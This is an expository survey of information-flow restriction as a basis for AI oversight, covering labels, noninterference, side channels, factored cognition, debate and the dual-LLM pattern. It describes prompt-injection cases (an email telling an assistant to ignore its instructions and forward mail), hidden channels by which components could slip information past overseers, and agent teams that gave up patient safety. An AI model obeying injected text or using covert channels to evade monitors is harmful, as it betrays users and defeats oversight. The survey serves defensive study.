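# Restricting information flow between the parts of an AI system as a basis for oversight

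## What it means to hide information from part of an AI system

Restricting information flow in an AI system means building it so that some parts cannot see, or cannot pass on, information that other parts hold. Security researchers developed most of the vocabulary for this in the 1970s and early 1980s, for shared computers running programs that users had no particular reason to trust. The idea applies to AI because many AI systems have several parts. An assistant that appears to the user as a single system may consist of several language models, or of one model that ordinary software calls repeatedly with different inputs, together with databases, search engines and other services.

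A *component* is any part of an AI system that has its own inputs and outputs, such as a single model call, a program, or a tool. A *channel* is any path by which information in one component can affect another component or an outside observer. Designers hide information from a component by closing the channels that lead to it or by limiting how much information they can carry. This appeals to people who check and limit what an AI system does, because a component cannot misuse information that never reaches it.

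### An assistant that reads and sends email

A language model produces each output using only what it learned in training and the text in its *context window*. The surrounding software supplies this text, which is limited in length and includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, and the results of earlier steps. The simplest way to hide information from a model is to leave it out of the context window.

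The model acts on the world through *tools*, functions such as "search the mailbox" or "send a message". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the usual arrangement, the agent loop, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a structured request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. To send an email, for example, the model only produces text requesting it, and the application decides whether to carry out the request.

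Suppose a user asks such an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. The application fetches the emails and adds their text to the context window. One email, from a stranger, tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model then requests that forwarding, the stranger's text has worked as a *prompt injection*, which is text in material an AI reads that the AI obeys as if its user had written it. (Some papers, including *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for hostile instructions that the user types in.) *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the problem to instructions and data sharing one natural-language channel. Nothing in the context window marks the user's request as an instruction and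 the stranger's sentence as data.

An attacker can also succeed without giving the assistant any instructions. Girrens and Wang describe an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. The assistant follows exactly the steps its user wanted, but sends the money to the attacker.

### Shortcuts and hidden messages

Designers hide information for two rather different reasons, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for the other.

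One worry is that a component will receive information it should not have. Suppose the email assistant's developer adds a second model to summarise the same emails independently, so that a program can compare the two summaries. If the second model can see the first summary, it can copy it, and the comparison will succeed whether or not the summary is accurate. Copying is a *shortcut*, a way to produce an approved answer from information the component was not meant to use, without doing the intended work. Prompt injection is also a problem of incoming information, but in that case an outsider supplies it.

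The other worry is that components may send out information that the overseer cannot see, through a *hidden channel*, meaning one that the designers did not intend or do not inspect. For example, the summary for the manager might carry a confidential detail in its choice of words, or a signal that only another model would detect.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, made a similar distinction for a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program may fail to perform as advertised, or it may leak the data to the program's owner. Lampson thought the first harm was easier to deal with in one respect, because wrong outputs give the customer evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Shortcuts in AI systems may not produce wrong outputs that could serve as evidence, because a shortcut by definition ends in an answer that somebody approved.

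### Labels and what they block

*Information-flow control* is the practice of labelling data by source and secrecy, and refusing actions whose labels break a policy. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave it a mathematical form. The model has a set of security classes, a relation that specifies which classes information may flow from and to, and an operation that assigns a class to anything computed from several inputs. Under mild assumptions these form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound, the lowest class into which both may flow. A value computed from two inputs takes the least upper bound of their classes. The simplest useful lattice has two classes, confidential and unconfidential, and forbids information from flowing from confidential to unconfidential.

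*Confidentiality* concerns who may learn a piece of data, and *integrity* concerns whether anyone can trust it. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit the security researcher Biba with observing that the two are mirror images. Confidentiality keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps it from coming from the wrong sources. Costa and colleagues give each piece of data both labels. In the email example, the user's request is trusted and public. The stranger's message is untrusted and, like the rest of the mailbox, confidential. Anything the model writes after reading both is untrusted and confidential.

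Labels can also be sets of people. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both, because the sets of permitted readers intersect. Integrity labels list possible authors instead, and these sets merge. If the same two groups could have written the emails, any of the four people may have influenced the summary.

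A policy then refers only to labels. One policy that Costa and colleagues discuss permits a consequential tool call, such as sending mail, only when its label is trusted. The application therefore refuses the stranger's forwarding request, however persuasive the wording. But it also refuses to send the manager the summary, because the model wrote it after reading the same untrusted message.

Sabelfeld and Myers use the term *label creep* for the general tendency of labels to only become more restrictive as data mixes, until the system blocks useful work. When Girrens and Wang turned on label checks in their system SPA, attacks stopped succeeding on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents, but the system's score for useful work fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute the drop mainly to legitimate tasks in which an action has to depend on outside data. Much of the design effort in this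 field aims to recover that lost usefulness.

### Flows without copying, and noninterference

Labels follow data most easily when a program copies it. Denning called this an *explicit flow* and contrasted it with an *implicit flow*, in which the choice of action reveals the information. An example is the line `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b starts at 1, anyone who reads it afterwards knows whether a was 0, although the program never copied a into b. This is true even when the condition is false and the assignment never runs, which leaves a monitor watching the program execute with no operation to check. Similarly, if an email assistant books a meeting with a lawyer only when a confidential message mentions a lawsuit, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the message, even though no word of it has left the mailbox.

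A definition that covers both kinds of flow has to concern what an observer can see, whatever path the information takes. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides such a definition, called *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. Formally, removing all of the first group's commands from any sequence that users might give a machine must not change the output that any member of the second group gets.

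In Sabelfeld and Myers's definition for programs, an observer cannot tell apart two executions that differ only in their confidential input. If the email assistant ran the same request on two mailboxes that differed only in one secret message, everything visible from outside would have to match. Language models add randomness, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, state the property for probability distributions. For every context and every pair of secrets, the distributions of what leaves the system may differ by no more than a small amount δ. They use this as a standard for comparison and do not claim that their own system meets it.

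Few systems built on language models could satisfy noninterference. Any token (a word or piece of a word) in a context window may weakly affect any later one, which is why *GIF* (2026) calls noninterference too strong a target for such agents. Costa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that use tools, because enforcing noninterference would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret. Designers therefore settle for weaker properties, such as explicit secrecy, which covers copied data but not implicit flows, or relative security, which requires a system to leak no more than a reference system.

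### Side channels

Even noninterference covers only what is listed as visible to an observer. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function captures all the information the system gives its users, and they set aside whatever users learn in other ways. Lampson had already described leaks that this can miss. A confined program might encode data in the bill for its services, or vary how heavily it loads the machine so that another program could read the message from the system's performance. Lampson called the latter a *covert channel*, meaning one not intended for information transfer. A leak that need not be deliberate is more commonly called a *side channel*.

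Sabelfeld and Myers list several covert channels that can leak information: how long a computation takes, whether it finishes, how often each random outcome appears, whether memory runs out, and how much power the machine draws. Which of them matter depends on the observer's position. Power consumption is a serious concern for a smart card, which draws its power from an untrusted terminal, but much less of one for an assistant in a distant data centre, where response time can still matter. Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model, and Denning left out covert channels in 1976. These exclusions are reasonable, but they are assumptions, and a proof that relies on ignoring timing gives no protection against an observer who can measure it.

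Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program could put into such channels, even if that meant slowing the program down. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much the channels could carry.

### Counting bits

The *capacity* of a channel is the most information it can carry, measured in bits. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) made the bit the standard unit. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits. More generally, a component that can return any one of n outputs conveys at most log₂ n bits each time. A yes/no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Twenty yes/no answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different sequences, so they carry at most 20 bits.

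Free text can carry far more information. If each word of a hundred-word summary were a free choice among a thousand words, the summary could hold almost 1,000 bits, enough for several passwords.

These figures are upper limits. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) compares two kinds of yes/no question about a secret. Asking "is it exactly this?" rules out one candidate at a time, so k questions can distinguish only k + 1 cases. If the question is "is it larger than this?", each answer can halve the candidates, and k questions can distinguish 2ᵏ cases. Fourteen halving questions are always enough to identify a four-digit PIN, while fourteen wrong guesses leave 9,986 of the 10,000 possibilities. Yet each answer has the same 1-bit capacity for both kinds of question. A designer who cannot control the questions therefore has to plan for the worst case and limit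 the number of answers as well as their size.

Average leakage can be a misleading guide to how easily an attacker can guess a whole secret. Smith describes a program that reveals a secret completely one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing. For a 64-bit secret, this program leaks about 8.2 bits on average by the standard measure, and an attacker has at least a one in eight chance of guessing the whole secret. A program that always reveals the last 9 bits leaks more by that measure, but it leaves the attacker only one chance in 2⁵⁵.

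A bound on capacity lets designers permit a limited amount of information flow. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) recommends rules of the form "at most k bits leak per execution" for programs that must reveal something to be useful. Such a bound can also limit how much untrusted input influences a system. If a component reads an untrusted email and may return only yes or no, the email's author controls at most 1 bit of what follows. Whether that is safe depends on the question. "Is this message about the project?" is fairly harmless, but if the question is whether to pay the invoice, 1 bit is enough for the email's author to control the decision.

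### Guarantees and measured rates

A claim that a system does not leak information can rest on a guarantee or a measured rate. A *guarantee* holds for every behaviour of the model, under stated assumptions. For example, if the application's code blocks outgoing mail whenever a request is labelled untrusted, the mail is blocked whatever text the model produces, provided that the labels and the code are correct. A *measured rate* is the share of test cases in which something leaked.

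The rate at which a model leaks information it has been told to protect can change sharply when the attacks change. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that instructs a model to verify identity and consent before disclosing private data. The model leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of the protected items under the attacks the defence's developers had considered, but between 43.8% and 75.6% under three new ones. They argue that the defence failed because the model decided whether the rules applied by reading a conversation the attacker controlled, so the safeguard was itself the thing under attack.

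More testing would not prove that no information leaks. Even after 300 attempts without a leak, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. That bound holds only if future attempts resemble the tested ones, which an adversary has good reason to avoid. Li and colleagues point out that a finite set of observations cannot establish noninterference, because the property compares distributions over every context an attacker might supply.

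Peters-Gill and colleagues show that attacks can rarely succeed on a benchmark even when a system's security guarantee fails. They studied CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions, in systems where several agents delegate work to one another. With each agent protected separately, attacks succeeded in only 0.2% of benchmark cases, against 12.9% with no protection. That low rate was accurate, but the guarantee did not hold for the system as a whole, because they had built an attack that worked even though each agent satisfied the guarantee on its own.

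For ordinary programs, guarantees can come from analysing the code. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning designed a check, simple enough to build into a compiler, that can prove a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on its confidential inputs. Nobody can prove how a large language model will behave by analysing its parameters in this way. The guarantees available for AI systems mostly concern the software around the model, and hold whatever the model outputs.

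Information-flow guarantees are attractive for oversight because they need not depend on trusting the model. Lampson likewise wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", including one that was trying to escape. Such a guarantee holds even if the model is dishonest, an attacker has fooled it, or the next version is cleverer, so long as the proof's assumptions don't depend on any of these things. Overseers must instead trust the people who assign the labels and write the surrounding code, and rely on their list of what an observer can see. The guarantee also covers only the stated property. For example, a label check can ensure that a stranger's email did not determine who receives a summary, but the summary may still be wrong.

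## Factored cognition: workers who each see only part of a problem

Factored cognition is the idea of splitting a hard question into small ones, giving each to a separate worker, and combining the answers. A worker may be a person or a single call to a language model. Most workers don't know the overall goal, whereas members of an ordinary team usually do. Goldhaber and Evans (2020), in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, call a subtask self-contained if somebody can solve it without knowing the wider task. For example, a piece of a hard physics problem should make sense to a person who has never seen the whole problem and doesn't know that it concerns physics.

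Much of the early interest came from *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that William Saunders explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. IDA starts with a worker whom people have reason to trust over short periods, such as a careful person working for fifteen minutes. Many copies of that worker cooperate on a question too hard for any one of them (amplification). Developers then train a fast model to imitate the whole group (distillation), and that model becomes the worker in the next round. If good behaviour survives every round, the result could be a very capable system that is still trustworthy. But the plan is only competitive if hard problems can be broken into pieces that each take a worker only a short time, and nobody knew whether they could.

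Ought, a research non-profit that took up this question in 2018, also had a less ambitious aim, which was to let people supervise the individual steps of a language model's reasoning as well as its final results. Its *Factored Cognition* describes splitting tasks as a prerequisite for making that reasoning explicit.

### One question and four model calls

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. The question is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, and the answer must be yes or no. The software calls the same model four times, each time with different text in its context window.

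| Call | What it sees | What the software leaves out | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | The full question and both permitted answers | Nothing | Two subquestions |
| First worker | "When was the band The Shins formed?" | Paramore, the comparison, the permitted answers | 1996 |
| Second worker | "When was the band Paramore formed?" | The Shins, the comparison, the permitted answers | 2004 |
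| Recombiner | The full question, both permitted answers, both subquestions and their answers | Nothing of substance | Yes |

Some subquestions depend on the answers to others. If the question had been who was US president when The Shins formed, the second subquestion would have contained a placeholder for the year. After the first worker returned 1996, the splitter would have filled in the year and sent "Who was US president in 1996?" to another worker, who would not have known that the original question involved a band. The splitter and the workers alternate until the splitter signals that it has enough information to answer the original question.

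If the software leaves the comparison out of a worker's context window and the worker cannot look it up elsewhere, the worker's answer cannot depend on it, however the model behaves. This guarantee is modest, since the answer can still be wrong. Separate contexts also don't correct a false belief the model picked up in training, because the same model answers every subquestion.

### What separate contexts changed

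Suppose the user adds, "I think the answer is no, but I'm curious to hear what you think." A model that reasons in a single context sees this remark before it writes anything, and it may slant its reasoning to agree with the user without saying so. The two workers who look up dates never see the remark.

To test whether this matters, Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared three ways of prompting a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. In ordinary *chain of thought*, the model writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single context. In the third, the full factored arrangement, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections to assess how *faithful* the written reasoning was, meaning how well it reflected the way the model actually reached its answer.

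Nobody can directly observe whether a model relies on its stated reasoning, so researchers used indirect tests. In one, they cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same final answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. A model that keeps its answer despite these changes probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. Two further tests added a source of bias to the prompt. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other, the correct answer to every example was option A.

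| Test | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without interference | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Final answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
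| Change in accuracy when every example's answer was A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The last two columns give the clearest comparison, because both methods use a question-and-answer format and differ mainly in whether the workers are isolated. On inserted mistakes, most of the improvement over chain of thought came from the format, and isolation added only about 5 points. With the suggested answer, isolation accounted for the improvement. Answering subquestions in one context left the model even more suggestible than chain of thought did, and putting them in separate contexts cut the loss by about two thirds. The methods differed little on the always-A test, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attributed the small gain to noise.

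Isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points relative to the same format in one context. Part of the reason may be that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without the surrounding context, then asked it again in much the same form. Accuracy was still 2.1 points higher than when the model saw worked examples and answered without reasoning. These figures are now dated. They describe one 2023 model on fairly easy questions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to split questions well might reduce the loss.

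### What still gets through

A 9.2-point drop is much smaller than a 21.3-point drop, but it still needs explaining, because the workers in the factored arrangement never saw the user's suggestion.

The subquestions may have carried the bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected isolation to reduce bias only if the subquestions did not contain the biasing feature. A splitter that has read "I think the answer is no" could ask "In which year after 2004 did The Shins form?" The worker sees only that question, which presupposes the answer. A paraphraser, a model that rewords text while keeping its meaning, would keep the presupposition. Any subquestion written in free text can carry a hint like this, whether the splitter put it there by accident or on purpose.

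Bias could also enter through the recombiner, which sees the original question, including the user's remark, and all the answers, and can disregard answers that don't fit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged this but expected the effect to be smaller than if the reasoning had been biased from the start. Their experiment therefore isolated the middle of the process but not the first and last steps, which are where knowing the expected answer would most help a model take a shortcut.

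### Inputs too small to hold an attack

Christiano wanted to restrict the ends as well, for a different reason. His *Universality and security amplification* warns of an *attack*, a series of messages that makes a normally cooperative worker stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding workers gives no protection, since ten copies of a person who read the same persuasive argument will all be persuaded. A corrupted worker can also pass the argument on.

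His remedy was to break every query into pieces too simple to contain an attack, which Saunders calls *low-bandwidth oversight*. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much of the input as possible. A low-bandwidth overseer may only look at inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this limit covers both the original query and the answers to subqueries. Workers have to pass along anything larger without any one of them reading all of it.

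Christiano defined a query's complexity as k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the chance of drawing query Q at random by some sensible procedure, so rarer queries are more complex. Testers can therefore search for simple attacks by brute force. One person writing a query every 30 seconds, full time, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He guessed that a search with a little selection for likely attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random drawing, so a test could cover the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries would contain no attack, fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and unsure about the range in between.

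The scheme then needs each subquery to be simpler than its parent query. Suppose every query has N subqueries, and half of the random draws first draw a query and then pick one of its subqueries. The chance of drawing a subquery Q′ is then more than 1/(2N) times the combined chance of all the queries that could produce it. So Q′ is simpler than its parent whenever the parent accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of that combined chance. With N = 16, the threshold is 1 in 32, or 5 bits. A worker who sees only the subquery and guesses the parent should be right at most one time in 32. "When did this event happen?" does well by that standard because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, while the leading question about The Shins does badly. Christiano was sure that his definition of complexity was not ultimately the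 right one, but the condition makes precise what is wrong with a subquestion that reveals its parent.

Saunders calculated how much a worker could see if the set of permitted inputs had 10⁸ or 10³⁰ members, which is roughly 27 or 100 bits. The worker could see 2 to 7 arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000, 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 greyscale pixels. He also pointed out that because the set is finite, a table listing the worker's response to each input could replace the worker. Anyone who doubts that a lookup table, consulted enough times, could do some task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it.

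### What the workers can no longer do

Translation is the standard example of a task that workers do worse under this restriction. A fluent speaker reads the whole sentence and draws on a feel for both languages that they could not write down. If no worker may see the whole sentence, none can use that feel. Christiano accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French and have to fall back on advice such as consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could instead learn to use outside experts safely.

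He was more hopeful about images. He had played a game three times in which two people argued about what a picture showed. They supported each claim with a simpler one (it's a cat because it has pointy ears, and this ear is bounded by two lines at a certain angle) until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. He thought the honest player could win quite easily. Three games are very little evidence, though, and the person choosing the claims could already see the cat.

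Saunders became more nervous about the plan. With high-bandwidth workers, an AI would in some sense learn to reason from people, including their common sense. With low-bandwidth workers, people must first work out explicitly how to reason in fragments of a few words before the AI has anything to learn. He advised judging the two versions separately, because people can easily credit the idea with both the competence of the high-bandwidth version and the security of the low-bandwidth one.

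Even when each worker sees only a small input, steps that look harmless can also combine into a dangerous system. Christiano gives the example of a group that asks "What does the user want?" and passes the result to a second worker, who is asked which behaviour is best according to those values. Together, these steps make a system that single-mindedly pursues whatever the first worker wrote down, including any mistakes.

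### Trials with human volunteers

In the autumn of 2018, Goldhaber and Evans tried something close to factored cognition with programmers. They used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and some code. Each player got ten minutes with a shared notes document and a code editor, then handed both to the next player, who was new to the problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

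The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain, of 41 players, failed at least partly because of a one-line bug that nobody could find in the ten minutes each had. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as wrong. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the entire ten minutes to read. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

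The result of four out of 40 is less damning than it sounds, because the volunteers worked only 48 hours in total. That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range for one person working alone. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five players. More importantly, the relay restricted time much more than information. Every player could read the original problem and all the notes, so the trial mostly measured how hard it is to take over somebody else's half-finished work.

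Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), did hide information. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and short quotations from the review to support the claim, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Participants who had not read the review judged one step each. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations, and others saw the main claim with its subclaims and were told to assume that the subclaims were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

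The analysis covers 49 trees, 25 of them for false claims, and 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of claims correctly with one layer of quotations, and 69% with subclaims as well. With both, it accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Those percentages overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each depth of tree. Under three other settings for the deepest trees, accuracy was 67%, 59% and 55%, while calling every claim false would have given 51%. The participants disagreed widely about individual steps. Ought also found no clear difference between one layer and two, even though some participants in the two-layer condition had more text to work from. A somewhat more reliable result is that nine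 of the trees for false claims contained a step that participants thought very weak, compared with one of the trees for true claims.

Ought also examined the errors, and several came from the isolation itself. In one case, a film review made clear that the film's activists were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but a false claim said they were in high school. The quotations seemed to support the claim because they called the activists "kids" and "brats". The evidence against it was scattered over thousands of characters, and rebuttals were limited to 200. In other trees, the subclaims were all on the right topic but did not together establish the main claim, and participants missed the gap. Overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine cases in which the method wrongly accepted a claim under the settings Ought used for this analysis.

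The isolation was also imperfect, because there were too few participants to give each person only steps from different trees. Some participants therefore judged one step while remembering another from the same tree. Ought called this information contamination, tried to avoid it through scheduling, and excluded judgments from people who reported it. Contamination is easier to avoid with models, since every call can start with an empty context.

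If success would have raised confidence in factored cognition, the disappointing trials should lower it a little. Goldhaber, asked what the relay showed about the larger question, thought there wasn't much to conclude, because the choice of problems, the teams and the software could each explain the failures. A defender can fairly add that IDA relies on trees far bigger than volunteers could fill, so it might work even if every feasible human trial failed. The way the trials failed is more informative than the solve rate. Ought expected deeper trees to help with scattered evidence, and perhaps they would, but deeper trees also have more steps at which somebody can miss a gap. EleutherAI, a research group that tried factored cognition on arithmetic in the GPT-3 era, found that a model made more mistakes as the problems became more deeply nested, and every step had to be right for the answer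 to be valid. If each step is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37% of the time.

### When every step looks sound

Better workers would make fewer random errors, but Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) described a failure that might persist even with excellent workers. They studied *debate*, a relative of factored cognition in which two AIs defend competing answers and a human judge examines only part of the argument. The debaters choose a claim to dispute, then a claim supporting it, and continue until they reach one small enough for the judge to decide. The hope was that an honest debater would steer the judge to the flaw in a dishonest argument, however large the argument was.

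This hope failed when human debaters argued over physics questions. The dishonest debater could often present an argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, though neither knew which step was wrong. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. They found no way to distinguish it from a long, correct argument whose opponent insists that it contains a mistake but cannot say where.

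Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know is a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. A debater who wants to deny this can pick a value X and claim that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. If the debater divides the range more finely, nearly every step of the argument becomes true. When one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. They don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because an honest debater could explain that factoring a number is far harder than showing that it has factors. In the physics questions, the two kinds of argument were much harder to distinguish.

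The result made some earlier theory less encouraging. Proofs had shown that debate could let a judge with limited time supervise answers whose full justification was exponentially long, but they assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have realistic limits, a judge can essentially trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn them.

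Factored cognition has the same problem. A reply to a reader describes the equivalent for IDA as a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. An overseer cannot always tell a bad tree of this sort from a good one without unpacking the entire tree. Isolating the workers doesn't prevent this, because none of them has taken a shortcut or read anything forbidden. Isolation may even make the problem slightly harder to detect, because the best clue that something is wrong is often an absurd conclusion, which the workers checking the steps can't see.

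Readers proposed several solutions. One was to make both debaters write down their whole argument in advance, so that each could quote the other's contradictions. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down, which gives up the original goal. Another reader suggested holding a debate about whether the argument was suspicious. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this was the obvious next step, but said that an expert may distrust an approach because they have solved hundreds of similar problems and this one feels messy, which is hard to prove to a layperson one step at a time.

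*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a computation that is short for an AI can become far too long when expanded into steps a person can judge. Natural schemes for exploring only part of the expansion run into obfuscated arguments. Theorists have since designed debates meant to mitigate this problem, but they disagree about how much the new designs help with recursive splitting in general.

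### Dividing the work without hiding it

Splitting a task can make a system less careful even when nobody hides anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost low. It could not do both, so they had to choose a compromise.

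Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

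On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they knew. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these three behaviours account for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. The estimate is statistical and relies on another model's reading of the transcripts. The link was weaker for news articles.

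This is a drawback of dividing work. It is not evidence about hiding inputs, because the programming agents had separate contexts but shared a workspace where any of them could open the others' files and run the whole program. They mostly kept to their own modules. Adding a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined written safety requirements with a safety lead, one agent who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. A strictly factored system has no worker in that position.

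## The dual-LLM pattern: a planner that never reads untrusted text

The dual-LLM pattern splits an AI assistant into a planner, which chooses actions, and a second model, which reads untrusted text. The planner receives the user's whole request, unlike a worker in a strictly factored system. The design withholds from it only material that an outsider could have written, such as emails and web pages, so a prompt injection in that material never reaches the planner.

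Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). He wanted an assistant that could, for example, add the action items in a colleague's email to a to-do list. Nobody had found a reliable way to stop a model from obeying instructions in text it reads, so he looked for a design that people could build responsibly even if nobody ever did. By his rules, a model that reads untrusted text must have no tools that an attacker could abuse. If it also handles private data, it must not produce links or images, because a web address can carry the data to whoever runs the site. A single model under these rules could do little that people want from an assistant, so Willison used two.

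### Two models and a controller

| Component | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model (the planner) | The user's request, the names of variables, and notices that a step has finished | Choose the steps and request tool calls |
| Quarantined model | Any text the controller gives it, including untrusted text | Return text |
| Controller | Everything | Run tools, store results under variable names, and show results to the user |

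The controller is an ordinary program, so it does not follow instructions written in an email. It stores text in variables with names such as `$VAR1`. The planner can specify what to do with `$VAR1` without reading the text it contains.

Suppose the user requests a summary of their latest email. The controller passes this request to the planner, which instructs it to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. Once the controller has done this, the planner requests a call to the quarantined model with a prompt to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the variable name with the email's text, runs the quarantined model, and stores its answer as `$VAR2`. It notifies the planner only that the summary is finished. The planner then instructs the controller to display a short heading followed by `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the text.

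If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But it has no tool for deleting anything, and the planner never reads its answer, so the worst result is a false or manipulative summary.

Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner must not see the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "complaint" and "other", the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of those words and then pass it to the planner. An attacker might still cause the model to return the wrong category, but cannot use the answer to send the planner any other text. FIDES, the system in the next section, develops this idea.

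The planner may not read anything else the quarantined model writes, even after other models have processed it, because an injection can make a model repeat the injection in its output. Some later work is less strict. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, uses the name "dual-LLM" for a defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. That defence works only if the summary leaves the injection out, so it can't guarantee protection, and tests can only measure how often it succeeds. We can learn little from those tests about Willison's design, because its planner never reads the summary.

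Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and all that work is wasted if one programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. An attacker could also manipulate a summary to persuade the user to copy scrambled private data into a website, and a user who pastes a stranger's text into a request gives it directly to the planner.

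### What an attacker can still change

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. *Control-flow integrity* means that the planner alone determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. *Data-flow security* means that untrusted text cannot manipulate the values passed to those calls or determine which conditions are met. The dual-LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity.

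How much this matters depends on where the values come from. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The planner can write the boss's address into the plan before anything reads the calendar. An injection in a calendar entry could change the body of the message, but not its recipient.

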